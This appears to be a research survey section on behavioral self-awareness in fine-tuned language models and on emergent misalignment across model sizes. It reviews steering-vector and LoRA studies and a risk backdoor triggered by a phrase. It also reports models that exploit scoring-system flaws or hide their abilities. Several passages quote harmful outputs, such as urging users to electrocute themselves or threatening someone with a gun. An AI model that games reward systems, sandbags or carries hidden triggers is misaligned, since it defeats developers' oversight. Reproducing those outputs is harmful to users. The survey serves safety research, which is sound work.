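The hidden facts in Treutlein and colleagues' experiments concerned cities, coins and functions, but a hidden fact can also concern the model itself. Suppose developers fine-tune a model on examples where the answer is always the riskier of two options. The examples don't label that option as risky or describe the model. If the model later calls itself risk-seeking, it has described a trait that the examples showed without stating.

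Researchers use the term "behavioral self-awareness" for a model's ability to describe a trait it was trained to show, without being trained to describe it. The term doesn't imply consciousness. *Tell me about yourself* (Betley, Bao and colleagues, 2025) tested this ability in models fine-tuned to seek or avoid risk. According to *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025), the models could report this tendency fairly accurately, with nothing in the prompt to reveal it.

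The training questions share very little wording with a question about the model's character. *Interim Research Report: Mechanisms of Awareness*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, gives one of the 288 questions as an example. In that question, the model chooses between posting a meme certain to get 100 likes and one that will get either 1,000 or none. The model replies with a single letter, and the risky option is A in some questions and B in others.

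### Three traits and a very small change

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, looked for the smallest change to a model that produces such self-descriptions. They used three settings from the original paper, with a different model for each:

- **Risky choices.** Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters, learned to prefer gambles to smaller but certain rewards.
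- **Insecure code.** A 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 made for programming learned to write software with security flaws.
- **Make Me Say.** Gemma 2, with 27 billion parameters, learned to play a game in which it has to get another player to say a secret word. It loses if it says the word itself or if the other player guesses what the word is. The secret word was "ring" in one version and "spring" in another.

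The researchers then asked the models about themselves. The coding model had to say in one word whether it writes secure or insecure code, or rate the security of its code from 0 to 100. The game model had to pick its secret word from a list of ten, define it, or name a movie with the word in its title.

The table shows the share of answers that Bozoukov and colleagues counted as self-aware. The first two rows are for LoRA fine-tuning, and the other two are for steering vectors.

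| Change to the model | Risky choices | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-1 LoRA in one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Full LoRA in all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Vector extracted from LoRA | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Vector trained directly | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

(The paper gives the rank of the full LoRA as 32 in one place and 64 in another.)

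A rank-1 change to one layer did about as well as a far larger one on risk and code, and somewhat worse on the word game. The scores don't show whether size matters, because each setting used a different model and different questions. Naming a secret word is also harder than choosing between "risk" and "safety".

The paper gives no score for the untrained models, so it's unclear how far the scores rose. The perfect score for risky choices is especially hard to interpret, because a model would also do very well if it answered "risk" to every question containing that word, even questions that weren't about the model.

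### What a rank-1 adapter adds

LoRA adds a term BAx to a layer's output. When the rank is 1, B is a single column b and A is a single row a, so the layer outputs

h = Wx + α(a·x)b

Here α is a fixed scaling factor, which Bozoukov and colleagues set to 256, and a·x is a single number that depends on the input. The adapter can therefore only push the output along one line, the direction b. The input determines how far and which way. A steering vector v is simpler still, because the amount is fixed too:

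h = Wx + v

If a·x is about the same for all text, the adapter and the steering vector do the same thing. If a·x is large for questions about bets and zero for poetry, the adapter changes the model on the questions but not on the poetry, and a fixed vector can't fully replace it.

Bozoukov and colleagues obtained their steering vectors in two ways. In the first, they ran text through the model with and without the LoRA adapter and subtracted one set of activations from the other at each of the last 20 tokens. They then took the first principal component of these 20 differences, the direction along which they vary most, and added it to the original model. In the second, they used gradient descent without LoRA to find a vector that made the training answers more probable.

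Both kinds of vector came close to the rank-1 adapter in every setting. The direction is fixed by the formula for a rank-1 adapter, but the experiment also shows that the amount doesn't need to vary much with the input.

### A nearly constant vector

Wang and colleagues provide stronger evidence because their adapter was less constrained. They fine-tuned one layer of Gemma 3 with a rank-64 LoRA adapter, which could add a different mixture of up to 64 directions at every token.

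They recorded what the adapter added at each of the last 20 tokens of a training example and of an unrelated passage about Nelson's pursuit of the French and Spanish fleets. This gave 40 vectors, and they calculated the cosine similarity for each of the 780 pairs. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Nearly all the absolute values were close to 1. The adapter had learned to add one direction, and it did so in the naval history as well as in the training text.

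For a model trained to make safe choices, the direction also had a readable meaning. Wang and colleagues compared it with the directions the model uses to output particular tokens. The ten closest included Chinese and Kannada words for reducing or being less, "lowering", and "cautious", as well as the seemingly unrelated "clarinet". The training examples were in English, so fine-tuning seems to have drawn on an abstract concept related to caution, which the model connects with words in several languages.

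To change the model's answers to the training questions, the vector has to change how the model uses the content of the options. Making risk-related words more probable wouldn't be enough, because the model answers with "A" or "B", and neither letter consistently stands for the risky option.

### Where the explanation fits

Not every task fits this account equally well.

| Task | What the model learned | How well one vector explains it |
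|---|---|---|
| Risky or safe choices | To pick one kind of option and, without further training, to describe the preference | Well: a vector added just before the answer is enough |
| Functions | What a meaningless function name stands for | Partly: the trained vector is added only at the name |
| Cities | Which real city a code number stands for | Partly, and with lower accuracy |
| Risk backdoor | To take risks only when a trigger phrase is present | The choices fit, but the model can't report the trigger |

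To know what "City 50337" means, a model needs a representation of the city and a link from the label to it. In the function and city experiments, Wang and colleagues supplied part of that link themselves by choosing where to add the trained vector. Vectors extracted from LoRA and added at every token also produced some correct answers about functions, but less reliably.

In the backdoor experiment, a fixed vector added at the same position in every prompt made the model take risks when the trigger was present and avoid them when it was absent. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vector changes what the last token attends to, so the model picks up information from the trigger when there is one. When they restored the original model's attention queries at that token, the trigger stopped working.

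Even when fine-tuning makes the same change for every input, the rest of the network can turn that change into different behavior in different situations. A constant vector can therefore produce a trained behavior that stays within a well-defined concept or one that spreads indiscriminately.

But the backdoor model couldn't describe what it had learned. It did worse than the untrained model when asked about the trigger, though it almost always chose correctly on new questions of the kind it was trained on. A model trained with LoRA failed in the same way, so the failure isn't specific to steering vectors. The *Interim Research Report* considers two explanations: that the original paper's success with GPT-4o was luck, or that Gemma 3 is too small.

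It's also unclear how precisely the vectors correspond to concepts. If fine-tuning teaches a model that a code number means London, the obvious vector is the model's activation for "London" minus its activation for the code number. This vector works well in early layers, but the vectors that training found had very little similarity to it, and training several times on the same function gave vectors with little similarity to one another. So a concept doesn't seem to have one direction that training must find, since many different vectors can lead the later layers to the same answer.

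### From risk to code

If different vectors can have the same effect, low similarity between vectors doesn't prove that they represent different things. This caveat applies to one of Bozoukov and colleagues' main conclusions, that self-awareness is specific to each domain. They fine-tuned separate copies of the same Qwen model on risky choices and on insecure code, obtained three vectors for each trait, and compared them across the two traits. The nine similarities ranged from −0.27 to 0.19.

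"Near zero" is a fair description of the nine similarities, but six of them are further from zero than chance would usually give. In a space with about 5,000 dimensions, the width of this model, two random directions nearly always have a similarity within 0.05 of zero. The similarity also depends on the method. The risk adapter's direction had a similarity of 0.02 with the code adapter's direction, but −0.27 with the component extracted from the code model.

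Bozoukov and colleagues also removed from each risk vector the component it shared with a code vector. Between 92% and 100% of the answers still counted as self-aware. The low similarities made this result almost inevitable, because removing a component with a similarity of 0.27 leaves a vector with 96% of its original length.

The more useful test applied a vector from one domain to questions about the other. With a risk vector, 18% to 22% of answers about code counted as self-aware, and with a code vector, 10% or 11% of answers about risk did. These rates are far below the 85% and 100% that the matching adapters produced.

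But a model could score low here and still have a general ability to know itself. The researchers probably added the risk vector to a model that still wrote secure code. If so, "secure" was the truthful answer, yet it would have counted as a failure. The test does show that the trait stays in its domain, since a model pushed toward risky bets doesn't start to call its code insecure.

### Self-knowledge or a general pull toward risk

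Two interpretations fit the risk experiment. The model may have some access to its own tendencies and use it to describe itself. Or fine-tuning may have strengthened a general "risk" direction that affects everything the model writes, including its choices and its descriptions of itself. In the second case, the self-description is accurate only because the same direction shaped both it and the choices.

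Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the steering-vector result. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey argues that a model needs privileged access to its own internals to describe a learned tendency. A model can still describe the tendency when training changed only a steering vector, and he takes this as a sign that the ability is at least partly introspective. The *Interim Research Report* takes the simplicity of that change as a sign that there is no separate mechanism for awareness.

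Questions about other people would help to distinguish the two.

| Question | If the model reports on itself | If a risk direction affects all its answers |
|---|---|---|
| Do you prefer risk or safety? | "Risk" | "Risk" |
| Does a cautious retiree prefer risk or safety? | "Safety", as before training | More often "risk" than before |
| How much risk does the average driver take? | The same estimate as before | A higher estimate than before |

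This tests whether the model attributes the trait only to itself or also to other people. Someone who learns that they like gambling doesn't usually conclude that retirees like it too. But people do sometimes assume that others share their tastes, so a small shift in how the model describes others wouldn't be decisive.

None of the studies here asked a risk-trained model such questions. The *Interim Research Report* came closest, comparing ten questions about the model's attitude to risk with ten versions that avoided the word "you". The answers changed little, and steering worked at roughly the same layers for both sets as for actual choices. This is only weak evidence for the general direction, because "Which is better, risk or safety?" still asks for the model's own opinion, and a model that reports on itself might well give the same answer.

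Even a clean result would be open to a third interpretation. Cocola (2025) found that GPT models trained on risky choices also changed in their broader behavior, and suggested that their self-awareness is closely linked to a change in persona. A model that has adopted the persona of a gambler might call itself a gambler and still describe retirees as careful. It would then pass the test by describing its persona, without inspecting itself.

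The same ambiguity affects self-ratings of harmfulness. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 models rated themselves as significantly more harmful after narrow training made them broadly harmful than they did before that training or after retraining reversed the harmfulness. A developer could use such ratings as a warning sign under any of the three interpretations, but the ratings would be safest to rely on if the model were actually reporting on itself.

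### Preferences for 100 characters

A single direction can't explain every accurate self-report. Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini to make choices on behalf of 100 characters, each of whom was shopping for one kind of thing. Macbeth, for instance, was always choosing a condo. The two options differed on five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. The character chose the option o with the larger total

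ω₁o₁ + ω₂o₂ + … + ω₅o₅

where ωᵢ is the weight on attribute i and oᵢ is the option's value on it. A weight of −80 on ceiling height would mean that Macbeth strongly prefers low ceilings. The training data contained 50 choices per character but never the weights.

The researchers then used the models' choices among new options to estimate how much weight the models actually gave each attribute. In separate conversations, they asked the models how much weight they gave each one.

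| Correlation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in use and the random targets | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Weights in use and the model's reports | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Weights in use and the untrained model's reports | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Weights in use and reports, after practice in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The last row shows results after a second round of training, in which the models saw the correct weights for half the characters and had to report those for the other half.

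A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the weights. But the 500 weights were random, and a model couldn't use common sense to guess a preference for low ceilings. A general tendency, such as favoring risk, also couldn't produce reports that vary with the weights from one character and attribute to the next.

This doesn't necessarily make the reports introspective. Plunkett and colleagues say that training on choices may have created a tendency to give the right reports as a side effect, without the model "looking inward". The reports also concern characters that the model was imitating, which is different from describing itself. Since each character shopped for only one thing, the experiment can't show whether the model associated the preferences with Macbeth or with condos. One way to test this would be to ask what Macbeth would want in a refrigerator.

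### When words and choices come apart

If one risk direction affected both what a model says and what it chooses, steering the model along it should change both. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, using four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and no fine-tuning. They built steering vectors from several sources and measured their effect on the models' choices in two gambling games and answers to two personality questionnaires. In one game the model decides how many cards to turn over, and in the other it decides how far to inflate a balloon that may burst.

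An effect counted only if it was much larger than the effects of random vectors. Each number in the table is a count of combinations of a method, a model and a game or questionnaire.

| Source of the vector | Changed the model's play | Changed its questionnaire answers |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of risk-takers and broad personality profiles | 0 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| The model's own choices in a game | 16 of 16 | Weak and inconsistent |
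| Instructions to take or avoid risk in a game | 11 of 16 | 24 of 32 |

Only the instructions regularly changed both, and much of their effect on play came from cues about quantity, such as "flip as many cards as possible". After Kocielnik and colleagues removed directions for such cues from the vectors, 32% of the effect on play remained.

The vectors that changed how a model played were also nearly at right angles to those that changed its questionnaire answers. Combining one of each with opposite signs made a model report more risk-taking while playing more cautiously, or the reverse, in 69% to 89% of attempts, depending on the model.

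The training data may explain why this result differs from that of Wang and colleagues, whose vector came from choices but also changed what the model said about itself. A vector based on a model's choices in one game kept only 7% of its effect in the other game, so it probably represented something like "turn over more cards" rather than risk. The 288 questions Wang and colleagues used covered many situations and had a preference for risk in common. Fine-tuning also searches for a vector that fits all its examples, whereas most of Kocielnik and colleagues' vectors are simple differences between averages. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may strengthen a link between words and choices that is weak in the original model.

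On this account, whether a narrow dataset teaches a broad concept depends partly on how varied the dataset is. Even when a model's words match its choices after fine-tuning, they may not match elsewhere. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared models' descriptions of their ordinary personalities with ratings by people. In the nine models it examined most closely, the descriptions and ratings were unrelated or opposed on every trait except wordiness.

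### Self-description by model size

The clearest comparison by size is in *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026). An introspection adapter is a single LoRA adapter that helps a fine-tuned model to describe what it has learned. Training one takes three steps:

1. The researchers fine-tune many copies of the same model, each with a known behavior. One copy might bring up tidal pools in any context, and another might add mistakes when asked to fix spelling.
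2. They train one shared adapter so that, when added to any of these copies, it makes the copy describe its own behavior.
3. They add the adapter to new copies, whose behaviors it never saw in training, and ask general questions such as whether they have any unusual characteristics.

Shenoy and colleagues did this with Qwen3 models of 0.6 billion, 4 billion and 14 billion parameters. With the adapter, the share of correct descriptions rose with size, from 37.7% for the smallest model to 77.3% for the largest. Without it, the share was below 10% at all three sizes.

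The adapter is trained on examples of self-description, so only the result without it measures behavioral self-awareness in the strict sense. Model size made no difference to that result. The low scores don't conflict with the perfect score for risky choices, because coming up with a description of an unusual habit is much harder than recognizing a trait when given a choice between "risk" and "safety".

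Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the adapter mostly brings out an ability the model already has. On the 14-billion-parameter model, a rank-1 LoRA in one layer did 69% as well as the full adapter, and even a single constant vector made correct descriptions 2.4 times as frequent as with no adapter. If they are right, larger models may represent their learned behaviors in a form that is easier to describe. But larger models may also have learned the behaviors better, or learned more from the adapter's training.

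The adapter's descriptions can be quite abstract. Shenoy and colleagues tested it on nine versions of a model that gave harmful answers to users who wrote in code. For seven of them, it identified at least once that the model no longer refused harmful requests, but it never mentioned the code. Shenoy and colleagues attribute the omission to the training data, in which the code's name appeared only in users' messages.

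This abstraction has limits. Another test model had learned 52 habits that exploit flaws in an automated scoring system. It reported having 16 of them with the adapter and 2 without it, and one of the 16 was a habit it had not learned directly. But it never reported trying to get high scores, which is the idea that connects all the habits.

An adapter can help models describe more of their behaviors, but it can also produce false confessions. When a model has none of the behaviors in the adapter's training set, the adapter often makes it claim one anyway. For example, two models that did hide their abilities said so in 33% of answers with the adapter, but comparable models that didn't hide theirs also claimed to in 15.8%.

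Other comparisons by size are less informative. GPT-4o's reports of its preferences were barely more accurate than GPT-4o mini's, and the uncertainty ranges overlap almost completely. OpenAI also hasn't published the size of either model.

### Do the internal features become more abstract?

If larger models have more general internal representations, fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples could strengthen more general concepts. Anthropic's 2025 work on features that a model uses across languages gives some support to the premise, as does Grosse and colleagues' finding that English texts influence Korean and Turkish queries more in larger models. Neither measures what fine-tuning changes, though.

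*Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) examines internal states such as a model's estimates of its own capability, of how risky a situation is, and of whether a prompt is a test. Among Qwen models, the states for risk and testing produced distinct behavior only at 30 billion parameters and above, while the state for how much effort a task needs did so at every size.

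The trend is clearer in a score that combines several indicators than in response length alone. Measured by length, the state for risk made a difference at 0.6 billion and 235 billion parameters but not at 14 billion or 30 billion. The largest Qwen model was also built to reason at length before answering, and the paper partly attributes its strong results to this.

The studies of steering vectors can't isolate the effect of model size, because none repeats the same task on several sizes of one model family. Wang and colleagues used only a 12-billion-parameter model. Bozoukov and colleagues trained models of two sizes on risky choices, but the smaller was a Gemma model and the larger a Qwen model. A better comparison would train every size in one family on the same risky choices, extract a vector from each, and measure its effect in other languages, on unfamiliar kinds of risk, and on questions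 about other people. If larger models learn the trait more abstractly, their vectors should work better across languages and kinds of risk without changing the models' answers about other people, such as cautious retirees.

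## Do larger models spread a narrow harmful lesson more widely?

Fine-tuning a model on wrong or dangerous replies can cause emergent misalignment, in which the model also gives harmful replies on unrelated subjects. Several groups have measured this effect in models of different sizes. Some found that it grows with size, and others found no relation.

### The insecure-code experiment

Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered the effect in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python, each paired with a reply containing a security flaw. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, some answers told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, or called for eradicating humanity.

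Schreiber and Goldstein's *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that 20% of answers were harmful on the eight questions that Betley and colleagues featured, compared with 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Betley and colleagues had picked the eight questions afterwards because the answers were interesting.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and that it did not appear with two control datasets:

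| Training set | What the user wants | What the reply contains | Broad harm afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Ordinary programming help | Code with a security flaw | Yes |
| Secure code | Ordinary programming help | Sound code | No |
| Teaching control | Insecure code for educational use | Code with a security flaw | No |

The secure-code control shows that fine-tuning on Python isn't enough to cause the effect. The replies in the teaching control also contain insecure code, but there a teacher has asked for an example of a flaw. In the set that causes the effect, the user wants working software and gets code with a hidden flaw. The two sets changed the model differently, which suggests that it picked up more than features of the code.

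The teaching control may also work for a simpler reason. When a request asks for insecure code, the model already gives such code a fairly high probability, so training changes the model less, and a smaller change may spread less. Inoculation prompting, a method for limiting unwanted lessons, relies on much the same idea. But the model still has to use the meaning of the request to give insecure code a high probability.

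Fine-tuning on data other than insecure code can also cause broad misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each question they generated a correct reply, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. All the wrong sets made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, and none of the correct sets did. The subtle errors had slightly more effect than the obvious ones, such as telling people never to see a doctor, so the effect doesn't depend on shocking language. It was also about as strong in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, so it can't simply be the loss of that training.

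### The same lesson in a different format

The format of the training examples, and not only their meaning, affects how often a model gives misaligned answers. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) changed the format of datasets while keeping their content. For example, they turned bad medical advice into Python functions that return the same advice, and insecure code into chats in which a user asks for a recommendation. The change of format reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. The advice format, which resembles the test questions more closely, had the stronger effect.

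Style seems to matter as well. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the internal features behind misaligned answers, and found stories about villains, domination and harmful plans. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same content did. They conclude that a relevant theme isn't enough, and that the structure of the replies or the phrasing typical of a model also plays a part.

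Small changes to a test question can change how harmful the answers are. Li and colleagues added a few random tokens to the end of each of the eight original questions, which left the meaning intact, and scored the answers for harmfulness from 0 to 100. The average score for a question varied by 51 to 74 points, depending on the model. A person with a malicious outlook would hardly become more or less malicious because of a stray word at the end of a question.

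Even with these results, emergent misalignment is more than a surface effect, because the test questions share almost no wording with the insecure code or the medical advice. But the lesson that spreads combines theme and format, so a study that compares model sizes using one dataset in one format could be measuring how sensitive each size is to that theme or that format.

### Thirteen models from 4 to 671 billion parameters

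Schreiber and Goldstein ran the widest comparison of model sizes. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models from four families on the insecure code, and separately on secure code. For the open models, they used LoRA and planned two runs with different random seeds, each a single pass through 5,400 examples.

To test the models, the researchers wrote 240 unfinished sentences in eight categories, such as deception, power-seeking and violence. One begins "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". After fine-tuning on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 continued with "end the friendship". After fine-tuning on insecure code, it described threatening the person with a gun and making them beg for their life. Each model completed every sentence three times, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 (misaligned) to 10 (aligned).

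The effect is the average score after fine-tuning on secure code minus the average score after fine-tuning on insecure code. This subtraction removes the harm that fine-tuning on any code might do. An asterisk in the table marks a statistically significant difference.

| Model | Parameters | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29* |
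| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 billion | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70 billion | 0.33 | −0.37* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00* |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 30 billion | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 billion | −1.46 | −0.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 0.07 | no data |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8 billion | 0.22 | 0.18 |
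| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4 billion | −0.28 | 0.28 |

Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned in both runs. Three other models did so in one run. GPT-4o also showed the effect, with a difference of 2.38. Across all 13 models, the correlation between size and effect was 0.67. If size made no difference, a correlation that strong would occur about 1% of the time (p = 0.012).

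The correlation depends heavily on the largest models, as Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge. The trend is weak among the nine models with 120 billion parameters or fewer. OpenAI hasn't published the size of GPT-4o, so the figure of 200 billion parameters is an outside estimate. Several of the large models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Schreiber and Goldstein counted all the parameters, and a different count could change the correlation.

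The effect also varied considerably among models of the same size. It was about twice as large in DeepSeek-V3.1, which has been trained to act as an assistant, as in DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, which lacks that training. By contrast, among the 70-billion-parameter Llama models, the base model showed a clear effect and the assistant almost none, although the two come from different releases.

The spread was uneven in GPT-4o. When asked for its wish, the model scored 98% for alignment after fine-tuning on secure code and 66% after fine-tuning on insecure code. When a user said they were bored, the scores were 97% and 95%. The model trained on insecure code had started to volunteer harmful ideas, but it still refused 98.1% of openly harmful requests, compared with 99.0% after secure code.

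### Medical advice and truthfulness

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with reckless medical advice, and this time all 12 of the models they trained became significantly misaligned. The correlation between model size and misalignment rose to 0.90.

The stronger correlation may partly reflect larger models learning the reckless medical advice more thoroughly, so it is not necessarily stronger evidence that the lesson spreads further in them. The advice overlaps with test sentences about safety and harm, so a model could lose many points by learning what the training data taught directly.

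The results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, are more informative because the test overlaps less with the medical training. Only seven of the 12 models became less truthful after that training, but larger models tended to lose more truthfulness (correlation of 0.72, p = 0.009).

### The harm usually follows the task

Schreiber and Goldstein also saved copies of the open models during training, to see when the harm appeared. They measured how much of the task a model had learned from the security of the code it wrote:

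task progress = (S₀ − Sₜ) / (S₀ − S_final)

where S₀ is the security score before training, Sₜ the score at step t, and S_final the score at the end. If the score falls from 80 to 24 by step 8 and ends at 20, the model has learned 56/60 of the task by step 8, or about 93%.

In the seven runs with a significant effect, the last copy that was not significantly more misaligned than its secure-code counterpart had already learned 93% of the task on average. DeepSeek-V3.1 reached that point by step 8 of 40 in its first run. Stopping early would have avoided the broad harm in all seven runs, while keeping at least 90% of the task in five of them and 75% and 87% in the other two.

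If a model learned to write insecure code through a concept, by first becoming malicious in general, the insecure code and the harmful sentences should appear together. Instead, most of the affected models learned the narrow skill first and the broad behavior later. Truthfulness fell in 13 runs, and in 11 of them the narrow skill again came first. In the other two, truthfulness fell before the model had learned more than 6% of the task, which fits learning through a concept much better.

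Training on medical advice gave a different result. On average, the last safe copies came after 39% of the reduction in training loss, and no model could reach 90% of the reduction without becoming broadly misaligned. This may again be because the advice overlaps with the test.

Stopping early doesn't always remove the lesson. "Safe" only means that 720 completions per model showed no significant difference, and a sample that size could miss a small effect. Schreiber and Goldstein also gave two early-stopped models instructions meant to bring out harmful answers, such as to be evil. The early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43–48% of the time, which was closer to the rate for the fully trained model (52–53%) than for the one trained on secure code (21–27%). When told to be evil, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 was closer to its secure-code version.

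OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't provide copies of a model from partway through training, so Schreiber and Goldstein lowered the learning rate for GPT-4o, which sets the size of each update, to 3% of the default. This removed 76.5% of the effect and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

### Better-aligned models fell further

Models with higher alignment scores before training lost more points when trained on insecure code. The correlation was −0.60, and it remained after Schreiber and Goldstein controlled for model size. They initially read this as a sign that emergent misalignment erodes a model's existing alignment.

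But the starting score didn't predict the gap between the insecure-code and secure-code versions (r = −0.15, p = 0.50). Well-aligned models seem to lose more from fine-tuning in general, and insecure code adds roughly the same amount of harm whatever the starting score. A model that starts near the top of the scale also has more room to fall, which could explain some of the correlation.

### Evidence against a size threshold

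Other groups have found either no trend with size or an effect in models far below 200 billion parameters.

Dickson (2025) compared models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, and the larger ones were, if anything, less misaligned (r = −0.63, p = 0.07). Schreiber and Goldstein, who report this result, calculate that the test had only about a 49% chance of detecting a real relation. They consider the result compatible with their own finding because misalignment was rare across that range of sizes.

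Chua and colleagues (2025) found more misalignment in the larger of two models from the same family. After training on bad medical advice, Qwen3-32B gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time, while the 8-billion-parameter version did so 0–9% of the time. Training on insecure code had no such effect on Qwen3-32B.

Turner and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest models that show the effect. According to Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, they went down to half a billion parameters. With 14 billion, they obtained 40% misaligned answers while 99% of the answers stayed coherent. Vetter and colleagues also found clear effects in every model they tried:

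| Model | Parameters | Medical | Legal | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 21% | 21% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 23% | 24% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 28% | 17% | 19% |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 35% | 25% | 27% |

The numbers are the rates of misaligned answers to the eight original questions. After fine-tuning on good advice in the same fields, no rate exceeded 0.5%. The largest model has the highest average, but its lead is modest and could be due to its model family rather than its size.

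*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* gives the most systematic evidence against a trend below 70 billion parameters. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of harmful behavior, excluding test items from the same field as the training data. For each behavior they calculated

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

where r is the rate before fine-tuning and r′ the rate after it. A behavior that rises from 20% to 60% has covered half the distance to 100%, so Δ = 0.5. The table gives the averages in order of size.

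| Model | Parameters | Average Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 0.217 |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 0.236 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 0.220 |
| Ministral 3 | 14 billion | 0.565 |
| Qwen3.8 | 27 billion | 0.001 |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 0.079 |
| Qwen3 | 32 billion | 0.197 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 0.306 |

Within the Qwen3 family, the smaller model changed slightly more, and the two Gemma 3 models changed about equally. The largest and smallest changes may have causes specific to those models. Ministral lost nearly 7 points on ability tests, so some of its errors could reflect lost skill. Qwen3.8 has an unusual architecture, and LoRA left much of it untouched. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset and tested no models near the sizes at which Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent effects.

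### Dataset, training or model family?

The dataset explains much of the disagreement. In Chua and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-32B resisted insecure code but not bad medical advice. In the eight-model comparison, insecure code produced no misaligned answers on average to the eight original questions, but it made discriminatory answers more common. Llama 3.3 shifted more than most models across the 13 datasets, yet insecure code alone had no consistent effect on it in Schreiber and Goldstein's runs. A threshold near 200 billion parameters is therefore plausible only for insecure code, and even there it is uncertain, because Qwen2.5-Coder-32B was one of the most affected models in the first experiment.

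The trend is strong in one study of bad advice and absent in another. The dataset doesn't explain the difference, but the training settings might. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the lower a model's loss on the training data, the more misaligned it usually became. Changing the learning rate schedule did not produce a model that learned the data equally well but was much less misaligned. This suggests that how thoroughly a model learns the narrow lesson strongly affects how widely the lesson spreads.

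This makes comparisons by size hard to interpret. Schreiber and Goldstein set each model's learning rate by a rule of thumb, so it may have varied with size. Domingues and colleagues used the same rate for every model, which may suit some sizes better than others. Vetter and colleagues used a rate ten times as high and got clear effects in small models. If larger models learn faster, after the same number of steps they will be further into the phase where the harm spreads. Some of the smaller models might also have become broadly misaligned with more training. A fairer comparison would stop every model at the same training loss or task progress.

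Model family matters too, and in the insecure-code study it is partly confounded with size. Schreiber and Goldstein tested no small DeepSeek models, so the 671-billion-parameter ones could be unusual for reasons other than size. Among their Qwen3 assistants, the average effect was zero at 4 billion parameters, 0.27 at 30 billion and 1.12 at 235 billion. This cleaner comparison is the study's best evidence that size itself matters, although it consists of three models and six pairs of training runs.

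### Concepts learned before fine-tuning

The most developed explanation of emergent misalignment is that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model learned in pretraining. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for such characters in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. From 2.1 million features, they selected 1,000 that became more active after training on bad advice. They then used each one as a steering vector on the original model to see whether it caused harmful answers.

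Ten features had a strong effect, several of them related to sarcasm. The strongest, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona", was most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them less so. Wang and colleagues suggest that writing as such a character makes bad advice more probable, so training on bad advice strengthens the character, which then affects answers on every subject.

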